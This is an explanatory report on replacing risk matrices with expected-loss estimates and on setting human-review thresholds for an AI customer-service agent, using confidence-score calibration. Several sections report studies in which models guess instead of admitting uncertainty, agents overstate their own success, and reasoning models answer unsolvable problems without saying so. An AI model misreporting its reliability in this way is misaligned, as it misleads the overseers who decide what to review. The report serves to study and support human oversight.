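Cox's argument is mostly mathematical. Evidence on how companies draw up their matrices comes from the oil and gas industry. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers that recommended matrices as good practice and included an example in use. The matrix in every paper broke at least one of Cox's design rules.

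In most of the papers, a higher number meant a greater risk, but in five it meant a smaller one. When the three researchers reworked a published drilling example with six levels on each scale, this choice changed which hazard the company should deal with first.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20, first | 2 × 3 = 6, second |
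| Loss of control of the well | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15, second | 4 × 2 = 8, third |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12, last | 5 × 1 = 5, first |

Elsewhere in their analysis, Thomas and colleagues assume losses of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million for the three hazards, so the expected losses are $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million. The more common scale therefore ranks the largest expected loss last, while the reversed scale ranks it first only by luck, since it gets the other two in the wrong order.

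The top category has no upper limit, so a loss of just over $20 million gets the same rating as a loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout in 2010. Moving from level 3 to level 4 raises the rating by a third, while the typical loss rises from $625,000 to $3 million. A small change in the ranges that define the levels can also greatly change the order of priorities, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of the same research.

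The retailer would face the same difficulty with refunds. A $1,100 refund is high impact if the retailer sets the boundary between medium and high at $1,000, but medium if it chooses $1,200 because the finance department already uses that figure. Neither boundary is wrong, but the retailer should try both and see which decisions change before relying on either.

### Do people give the same ratings?

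Even a perfectly designed matrix needs reliable ratings, and people often disagree about them. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings remained widely scattered after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the differences to the assessors' beliefs and worldviews, which they seldom acknowledged openly.

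Professional experience doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, a study at a large European airline, ten accident investigators assessed 12 real events and showed only low to moderate agreement on the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk. The group was small, but the investigators were trained and were judging events in their own field. A committee rating a new AI agent usually has less experience to draw on.

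Ratings can also be biased in predictable ways. *Risk matrix input data biases* (Smith, Siefert and Drain, 2009) found that likelihood ratings in industry data clustered towards the middle of the scale and that consequence ratings were too high. Thomas and colleagues checked the six oil and gas papers that had enough data and found that 83% of probability ratings were away from the extremes of the scale, compared with 52% of consequence ratings.

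The effect of a disagreement between assessors depends on the rule used to combine the ratings. If a second assessor rates the business impact of the retailer's draft settlement as 4 instead of 3, the sum rises from 10 to 11 and the product from 36 to 48. If the organisation uses the highest rating, that one change moves the case from 3 to 4, the top level. If the second assessor instead raises the uncertainty rating from 2 to 3, the highest rating stays at 3. An organisation that uses the highest rating should have two people rate each case separately, then discuss the cases where only one of them gave a 4.

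People can also misread the finished matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which matrices weren't always better than a short text at presenting risks. Participants understood matrices better when the labels showed how steeply a scale rose, for example with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The first experiment used hypothetical flood risks and members of the British public, so the results don't show how well a trained committee would decide. Changing the labels takes little effort, though, and the retailer could also write typical losses in dollars beside each level.

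### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of risk matrices mostly point to their use in meetings. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but argues that they can be very effective for getting timely results in a risk workshop. Lehigh University makes a similar case for its sliders. Lawyers, engineers and managers often misunderstand each other because each is thinking of a different danger, and naming the factors helps them see where they disagree.

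Listing and rating the factors separately is useful because it can show where people disagree. Suppose the retailer's lawyer calls the agent too risky and the sales director calls it safe. Separate ratings might show that they agree about refunds and disagree only about bank accounts. They could then settle the disagreement by looking at how the agent checks identity. Adding the ratings together would help them very little.

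Thomas and colleagues, who are strong critics of risk matrices, accept that using one may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people to discuss the risks will help. But they object to using matrices for decisions of any consequence. They knew of no published study showing that matrices improve such decisions, and Cox also found little rigorous research on the question. This lack of evidence doesn't show that matrices make decisions worse than the unaided judgement they replace, but an organisation can't point to a matrix's popularity as proof that it works.

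The mathematical criticism also assumes that expected loss is the correct measure of risk, and an organisation may have good reasons to use a different one. A one in a million chance of a death and a certain loss of a few dollars might have similar expected costs, but few people would give them equal attention. This justifies a deliberate rule for extreme harm, but not a ranking that changes when someone reverses the scale's numbering.

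### Estimating the loss directly

The main alternative is to estimate probabilities and amounts instead of choosing levels. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 20 bulk cancellations a month and gets 1% of them wrong, losing $8,000 each time. The expected loss is $1,600 a month. The agent also drafts 300 settlements a month, of which 4% contain an error. If employees miss half of those errors and each missed error costs $150, the expected loss is $900 a month. The retailer can then see that the expected loss from cancellations is $700 a month higher.

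If the retailer isn't sure that the error rate for cancellations is 1%, it can use a range instead. A rate between 0.2% and 3% would mean a loss of between $320 and $4,800 a month. That range includes $900, so the retailer doesn't yet know which task is worse. It could find out more by testing the agent on old cancellation requests. A rating of "medium" wouldn't show this uncertainty or how to reduce it.

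Krisper recommends taking this further with simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value from the range for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total loss each time. The results show how likely the organisation is to lose more than any given amount, including in rare disasters that an average would hide. The organisation can then compare these probabilities with the risk it is willing to accept. The retailer, for example, might tolerate a 10% chance of losing more than $50,000 in a year.

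Estimates also help when an organisation chooses between controls. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that choosing measures in order of priority may not reduce risk the most when their effects are correlated. Suppose impostors would steal $60,000 a year through changes of bank account. Calling customers back would prevent $48,000 of that, and a two-day delay would prevent $42,000. A stock check before cancellations would save $15,000. If the retailer can afford only two of the three, it would choose the calls and the delay from a ranked list. But with the calls in place, the delay could prevent at most another $12,000 of theft, so the stock check is the better second purchase.

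Direct estimates also have limits. They take longer, and a guess can look more reliable when it is stated in dollars. Some harm is also very hard to price, such as the danger to a woman whose violent former partner learns her address. An organisation that leaves out such harm because it has no figure for it is in effect valuing it at zero.

### When each rule is defensible

Adding ratings is a reasonable way to decide which of 50 AI proposals to examine first, because a mistake in the order causes only a delay as long as somebody eventually examines them all. Adding ratings is a poor way to decide permissions, because a low rating for data sensitivity doesn't make up for an irreversible action.

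Multiplying the factors is defensible when they are real probabilities and amounts, because the product is then an expected loss. There is little reason to multiply ratings from 1 to 4. The product looks more precise than the sum, but it depends just as much on arbitrary numbering, and a single low rating hides a high one more than it would in a sum.

Taking the highest rating works well for choosing a risk tier before deployment, when too many controls are better than too few. The organisation has to define the levels so that a 4 is about equally serious on every scale. If most projects end up in the top tier, the tier no longer helps the organisation decide which projects need the most attention, and it should tighten its definition of a 4 or replace some ratings with gates.

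Gates are the best rule for actions that the organisation is never willing to leave to the agent alone. The retailer should start with gates that send every change of bank account and every irreversible cancellation to an employee. It could then use expected losses to decide which refunds are small enough to pay automatically.

The confidence score can still be used after the gates. A low score could send a $15 refund to an employee for review when the agent would otherwise have paid it, but a high score should never allow a bulk cancellation that a gate has stopped.

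## What does a confidence score measure, and how accurate is it?

A low confidence score is a good reason to send a $15 refund to an employee for review only if refunds with low scores are wrong more often than the rest. This depends partly on where the score comes from. At least five different numbers are called a "confidence score", and any of them could appear on a reviewer's screen as 93%.

### Where scores come from

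The simplest score comes from a classifier, a model that picks one option from a fixed list. Suppose the retailer uses one to label each message as a refund request, a cancellation or a delivery question. The classifier gives each option a raw number, and a formula called softmax turns these into probabilities. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

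The score is the highest of the three. It estimates the chance that "refund request" is the right label, assuming one of the labels is right. If the customer is actually threatening to sue, the three probabilities still add up to 1, and the top one may still be high.

A language model has no such list when it writes a reply. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these, so it shrinks as the reply gets longer. If a reply has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of 0.12. Developers often adjust for length, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains, and the usual adjustment would give this reply a score of 0.9.

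Even then, the number is the probability of a wording, not the probability that a claim is true. "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" and "Expect it on Tuesday" make the same claim, but the probability is split between them. If the model gives them 0.4 and 0.35, the chance that it will say Tuesday is at least 0.75, much higher than either number suggests. But 0.75 is still only the chance that the model would write one of those two sentences, and it could be that high even if the parcel is stuck at a depot.

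Many companies can't use token probabilities because the providers of commercial models often don't disclose them. They can instead ask any model to state its confidence as a number, but that number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. Early results were consistent with this. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), GPT-4 and several older models mostly gave scores between 80% and 100% on maths problems, often in multiples of five, but were right much less often than those scores implied.

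Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Suppose an agent answers a delivery question ten times, each in different words, and seven answers mean Tuesday, two mean Wednesday and one means Friday. Comparing the wordings would show no agreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning first. It then multiplies each group's share by the natural logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign. The semantic entropy in this example is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant Tuesday, and about 2.30 if they had ten different meanings.

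Agreement among repeated answers measures how consistent the model is. A model that learned last year's returns policy may give the same wrong deadline ten times out of ten. Repeated sampling also costs several times as much as a single answer.

The fifth source is a separate model trained on past outputs marked right or wrong. It estimates how likely an output is to be wrong, based on similar outputs in its training data. Some of these models score only the finished result, while others score each step. To train one, the retailer would need many past cases that employees had checked.

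A company without those records could ask a second general-purpose model to judge each answer. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. On difficult questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers, but also 40% of the wrong ones. If it performed similarly on 1,000 of the retailer's replies, including 100 wrong ones, about 40 of those 100 would pass.

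#### Confidence in what?

A confidence score can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. For example, an agent can be rightly confident that it understood a request to change a bank account, even though the request came from an impostor. The score also doesn't usually show why the model is uncertain. Two cases might both score 0.6 but need different responses. If a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order", the message is ambiguous and the agent should ask which one. If the agent doesn't know the returns deadline for heaters, it should look up the policy, because asking the customer wouldn't help.

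### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its outputs are correct. For example, 90% of the outputs that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.9 are correct, as are 60% of those it scores at 0.6.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An assessor sorts outputs into bands by score, finds the gap between each band's average score and its share of correct outputs, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of outputs in its band. Here is an invented example with 1,000 of the retailer's replies.

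| Average score in the band | Replies | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 45% | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| All replies | 1,000 | 76.5% | | ECE = 0.095 |

The scores are too high in every band, so the agent is overconfident. ECE measures only the size of the gaps, not their direction, so an agent whose scores were too low by the same amounts would also get 0.095.

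The result also depends on how the assessor draws the bands. Suppose half the replies in a band score 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half score 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. The band's average score and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap between them is zero, even though the replies with higher scores are right less often.

### Discrimination

Suppose the agent gives every reply a score of 0.9, and 90% of its replies are correct. The score is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but it can't help the retailer find the 1,000 wrong replies among its 10,000 monthly cases. Any review threshold would send either every case to an employee or none.

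To sort cases, a score must rank correct outputs above wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1. Random scores get about 0.5, and so does the agent that always answers 0.9.

Conversely, an agent's scores can separate correct replies from wrong ones but be poorly calibrated. If the agent scored every correct reply at 0.6 and every wrong one at 0.5, its AUROC would be 1, but with 90% of replies correct its ECE would be 0.41. Employees who reviewed every reply scored at 0.5 would catch every error. The retailer could discover this only by comparing scores with outcomes, because anyone who read the scores as probabilities would expect the agent to be wrong almost half the time.

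Some models with low calibration error may still be poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 398 proofs in theoretical computer science. In one setting, an automatic checker accepted 2.0% of its proofs, and a variant of calibration error was 1.7%. A model could get an error that low by giving nearly every proof a very low confidence score, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.8 could pick out its few good proofs.

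### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Overconfidence was a problem before chatbots. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues, drew attention to it and is the standard reference for a simple correction called temperature scaling. The developer divides a classifier's raw numbers by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.936 to 0.736. The developer picks the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit a set of cases with known answers.

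Temperature scaling leaves the top option unchanged, so it doesn't correct any errors. When there are only two options, it also leaves the ranking of cases by score unchanged. It can fix scores that are consistently too high, but not scores that fail to separate good answers from bad ones.

Language models' overconfidence comes partly from the later stages of training. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that calibration got worse after further training on human feedback. Later reports mostly leave out calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public documents for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They may have missed isolated cases, but a company that buys a model usually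 can't look up how reliable the model's confidence scores are.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the way developers train and test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

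Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main existing tests are scored instead of adding new hallucination tests. They argue that developers will keep training models to guess as long as the leading tests reward guessing. The retailer should watch for the same mistake when it tests its own agent. If it counts only resolved cases, an agent that asks for help will look worse than one that guesses.

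*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets, with questions that have unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Extra training in reasoning, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in maths and science.

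#### Does reasoning help or hurt?

Other studies found that reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning models in every set-up tested, including several where the non-reasoning models were given more elaborate prompts.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of 11 models, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models in one test. The test asked models to guess how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers could calculate the true chance from US life tables. The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with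 0.150 for the six chat models.

These results don't necessarily contradict AbstentionBench. A model that gives a confidence of 30% when asked for a score may still answer the question, rather than decline, when it isn't asked for one. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states register that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't report it. The retailer should therefore ask its agent for a confidence score and use software to decide what to do with it, instead of relying on the agent to decline.

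*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found, however, that reasoning models were no better calibrated than others on tasks with many steps, and were sometimes worse.

### How accurate is confidence on questions?

Michael and colleagues found that, across all their question sets, the models' average confidence was 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks. For guesses of a person's lifespan to within a year, their stated chance of being right was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%. On easy science and reading questions, nearly all the models were underconfident. People show the same pattern, and a likely reason is that confidence changes too little with difficulty.

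These models date from 2024 and 2025, and include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Choi and colleagues tested eight newer models on 1,000 university-level questions with images, and all eight were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, but its confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points. For the worst model, the gap was almost 60 points. On 8,000 text questions, answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate, but the gap between confidence and accuracy varied greatly from model to model.

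Models from the same generation can differ widely in how overconfident they are. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer questions using a set of invented financial documents. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, and was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 92 and was right 89% of the time. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. Its automatic grader also sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, so the models may have been less overconfident than these results suggest.

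The most accurate model isn't necessarily the best calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A confidence score of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a lower Brier score is better.

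| Model or tester | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| Random guesses with a stated confidence of 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score doesn't by itself prove good calibration. The comparison with people is also weak because it includes only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question.

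Studies that find confidence scores more accurate usually use structured tests. *BAS* (2026) found that the leading models had almost no calibration error on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, but were severely overconfident in harder settings. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found that models were right more than 90% of the time on Brazilian university entrance exams when they reported little uncertainty. The retailer can therefore expect more reliable scores when a model chooses between three labels than when it judges a long reply about an unusual complaint.

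### Can agents predict their own success?

An agent's confidence score has to cover a whole chain of steps, any of which can go wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software repair tasks. After one agent wrote a fix, a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked. The models date from late 2025 or early 2026, before GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

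| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC values are a bigger problem for a routing rule than the overconfidence. The estimates for good and bad fixes overlapped almost completely, so no review threshold would have separated them well. The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and the true value for GPT-5.2-Codex could plausibly lie between 0.46 and 0.70.

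Estimates made before work began were slightly better at ranking tasks for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. A plausible fix may make the reviewing agent overconfident. For one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting because the fix depended on a technical name it couldn't check. The reviewing agent saw a neat-looking fix and estimated 82%, but the fix failed.

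Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but the estimates fell about equally for good and bad fixes, so the ranking didn't improve. A statistical correction similar to temperature scaling brought ECE down to 0.01. For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more for bad fixes, the change that would improve routing, but the evidence was weak. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

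Agreement between different models was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Before starting, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Other tests also found that agents overrate themselves:

- GPT-5.1 agents had an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 on five sets of tasks in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026).
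- Models that predicted their success at computer tasks from the description alone were too optimistic by 13 to 41 percentage points in *Blind Spots* (2026). GLM-5.2, the larger model, was the least overconfident, and a small Qwen model was the most.
- When a supervising agent estimated how often repeated data analyses would reach a more positive conclusion, its estimates barely tracked the real results in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026).

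Some newer models overestimate their own results, while others underestimate them. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents built programs and estimated their own test results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their results by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its results, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for a program that got less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its results, often by more than 10 points, and predicted 86% for two programs that got 99.5% and 96.7%. If a company lowered every estimate by 20 points to correct for Opus 4.8, it would make Opus 5's estimates less accurate.

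#### A bad estimate that still ranks well

Confidence scores can be far too high and still be useful. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, as unsolved and rated its chance of solving each at 50% or higher. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty.

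| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved nine, and its ECE was 0.513. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, higher than that of any coding agent in the table above, and it was over three times as likely to solve problems it gave at least a 75% chance as it was to solve the rest. Someone could use the ranking to decide which problems to try first, but couldn't use the percentage to tell whether a particular attempt would succeed.

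The way the model chose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. When estimates contain random errors, picking the highest ones selects many that are too high. On the fixed set of proofs in *TCSAlgBench*, which the model didn't choose, GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration error was only 4% to 12%, depending on the setting. The sample of solved problems is also small, and some had similar proofs, so the ranking might be less accurate on a new list.

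In a 2025 study, Barkan and colleagues found that most models could rank tasks by their chance of success better than at random, but that newer and larger models were generally no better at it, except among Claude models. These results predate the newest models discussed here. After seeing examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions about which tasks to attempt, while others didn't change.

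### Training for better scores

If training rewards guessing, changing the rewards should reduce it. A developer could subtract the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Its average penalty would be 0.57 if it stated 90% confidence and 0.21, the lowest possible, if it stated 30%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) takes this general approach, rewarding models for calibration as well as correct answers.

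The best calibration figures come from decision models, which score a list of possible answers without writing any text. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) trained one partly to match the probabilities of other models, including one that had reasoned about the question first. This taught it how much doubt remained as well as which answer was best. On an independent leaderboard, GLiDE's average confidence was 82.6% and its accuracy 81.5%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0%. The 56% of answers with confidence above 90% were right 97.4% of the time.

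GLiDE's developers wrote the paper, but the leaderboard's maintainers calculated the results on questions the developers had never seen. Other decision models near the top of the leaderboard were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points, so the format alone doesn't guarantee good scores. GLiDE's ECE ranged from 1.8% on language tasks to 7.5% on knowledge questions.

The retailer could use this kind of model to sort messages or choose between "pay", "refuse" and "ask an employee", because the retailer can list those options in advance. It would still need a language model to write the replies, and the letter accompanying a refund could be inaccurate even if the first model's confidence in the decision to pay was well calibrated.

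### Checking scores on real cases

Since calibration varies so much between models and tasks, the retailer has to compare its own agent's scores with actual outcomes. This comparison has to include high-scoring outputs, which take effect without review. Employees already review the low-scoring cases, but the retailer can't use those to learn how often high-scoring outputs are wrong.

Choi and colleagues tested a better method on GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions. They grouped the answers by confidence and checked a random sample from every group. When they divided 200 checks among the groups in proportion to group size, their estimate of the model's overall accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. Dividing the checks equally raised the error to about 4.6 points, because too few went to the large group of confident answers. The method works even if the scores are badly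 calibrated, since it uses them only to form groups.

Checking 200 cases at three minutes each would take the retailer ten hours. This would give a fair estimate of overall accuracy, but the 200 cases would include, on average, fewer than one of the month's 20 bank account changes, so the retailer would have to check those separately.

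## How is the threshold for human review set?

Once the retailer has checked its agent's confidence scores against real cases, it can decide how low a score must be for an employee to review the action. This threshold depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review, so the retailer needs a different one for each type of action.

### Weighing the error against the review

Suppose the agent is about to pay a refund and gives it a score of 0.90. If the scores are well calibrated, the refund has a 10% chance of being wrong. A wrong refund costs the retailer $80, so paying without a check has an expected cost of $8. A review costs $4, counting the employee's wages and the delay to the customer. If the employee catches every mistake, a review avoids an average loss of $8 for $4, so it is worth doing.

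In general, let p be the score, L the loss from an error and c the cost of a review. A perfect reviewer is worth using when

(1 − p) × L > c

The review threshold is therefore 1 − c/L. For refunds it is 1 − 4/80, or 0.95. If a wrong bank account change costs $2,000, the threshold for account changes is 0.998.

Researchers call handing a case to a person the "reject option", because the machine makes no decision. C. K. Chow published the classic analysis of it in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of handing over can differ from case to case. If the cost of an error is set to 1, a classifier should hand over a case when the probability of its most likely answer is no higher than 1 minus the cost of handing over. Dividing the retailer's cost of handing over, c, by its cost of an error, L, puts its costs on the same scale.

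Real reviewers miss some errors. If employees catch only 70% of them, a review prevents only 70% of the expected loss, and the condition becomes

0.7 × (1 − p) × L > c

This lowers every threshold. The losses in the table are invented, and the figure for delivery questions covers only routine mistakes, not the disclosure of an address.

| Action | Loss from an error | Threshold if reviewers catch every error | Threshold if they catch 70% |
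|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a delivery question | $5 | 0.20 | Review is never worth its cost |
| Pay a refund | $80 | 0.95 | 0.929 |
| Change a bank account | $2,000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Cancel a bulk order | $8,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 |

Any single threshold would be wrong for most of these actions. If the retailer used 0.95 for everything, an account change that scored 0.96 would go through unchecked, and the retailer would accept an expected loss of $80 to save $4. If it used 0.998 for everything, employees would check refunds that scored 0.99, spending $4 each time to avoid an expected loss of 80 cents.

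Under the formula, the worse the reviewers are, the fewer cases they should review. This makes sense for refunds, since checks that don't work aren't worth paying for. For account changes, poor reviewer performance is a reason to look for a better check. An account change that scores 0.99 has an expected loss of $20 without review. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors reduce that to $6, and the remaining loss may still justify adding a call to the customer.

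Reviewers also sometimes block correct outputs. Suppose employees refuse 2% of correct refunds, and each of these refusals costs the retailer $50 in complaints and lost business. The threshold for refunds then falls again, from 0.929 to about 0.912.

#### More than one way to be wrong

A single value for L doesn't account for some mistakes being much worse than others. The more general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares the cost of handing a case to a reviewer with the expected loss across all possible mistakes.

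Suppose a refund has a 96% chance of being right, a 3% chance of being $20 too high, and a 1% chance of going to the wrong person, which would cost $400. The expected loss is 60 cents plus $4, or $4.60. An employee should check this refund, even though the model's confidence score of 0.96 is above the usual threshold.

Under the same rule, a less likely answer can be the better choice. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that a customer wants to cancel an order, a wrong cancellation costs $200, and wrongly keeping the order costs $10. Cancelling has an expected loss of $60 (30% of $200), and keeping the order has one of $7 (70% of $10). If the agent has to act alone, it should keep the order. But a review costs less than $7, so the agent should ask an employee.

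#### When the scores are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known, which they usually aren't. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. If refunds that score 0.97 are right only 90% of the time, the retailer will pay them automatically, expecting to lose an average of $2.40 on each, but it will actually lose an average of $8.

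The retailer can avoid this by using error rates from cases it has checked. It should review a refund when more than 5% of refunds with similar scores have turned out wrong. If the error rate passes 5% once scores fall below 0.98, the threshold should be 0.98, even though the formula gives 0.95. This works only if refunds with lower scores are wrong more often. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case, which would help if, for example, the agent were overconfident about damaged goods but not late parcels.

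The method doesn't work for bank account changes, because they are too rare. To use a threshold of 0.998, the retailer would have to know that the agent is wrong less than once in 500 changes, and it would take more than two years just to see 500. The retailer should still send every account change to an employee.

### Error and coverage

A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but gives employees more work. The retailer can estimate both effects by testing several thresholds on 1,000 past refunds whose outcomes it knows. The invented figures below assume that each review costs $4, each wrong refund paid costs $80, and employees catch every error in the refunds they review.

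| Review threshold | Refunds reviewed | Coverage | Wrong refunds paid automatically | Error rate of automatic refunds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% | $4,000 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90% | 20 | 2.2% | $2,000 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 80% | 12 | 1.5% | $1,760 |
| 0.97 | 300 | 70% | 8 | 1.1% | $1,840 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 40% | 2 | 0.5% | $2,560 |

The threshold from the formula, 0.95, has the lowest total cost. Reviewing all 1,000 refunds would cost $4,000, exactly as much as reviewing none.

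A graph of the error rate against coverage shows how useful the score is. If the score separates good refunds from bad ones well, the error rate stays near zero until coverage is high. If the score is useless, the curve is flat at about 5%. Reviewing 200 refunds would then catch about 10 of the 50 errors, compared with 38 in the table.

The first reviews are the most valuable. In the example, the first 100 catch 30 errors, the next 100 catch eight, and the 100 after that catch four. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's finding that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases equals the error probability at which the system starts rejecting. For refunds, a $4 review breaks even if it has a one in 20 chance of catching an $80 error. The second 100 reviews catch errors at a higher rate than that and the third 100 at a lower rate, so the retailer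 should stop at 200.

#### When reviewers run out of time

Many organisations can't choose the cheapest threshold because they don't have enough reviewers. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020) describes setting the threshold either by putting a price on each case handed to a reviewer or by capping in advance the share of cases handed over.

If the retailer's employees have five hours a month for refunds and each review takes three minutes, they can do 100 reviews. That sets coverage at 90% and the threshold at 0.90. The curve also shows that another 100 reviews would cost $400 and prevent $640 in losses, which is a reason to find five more hours.

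Once an organisation has the curve, it can easily pick a new threshold when costs change, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out. If reviews cost the retailer $8 each in December, when employees are busiest, the best threshold for refunds falls to 0.90.

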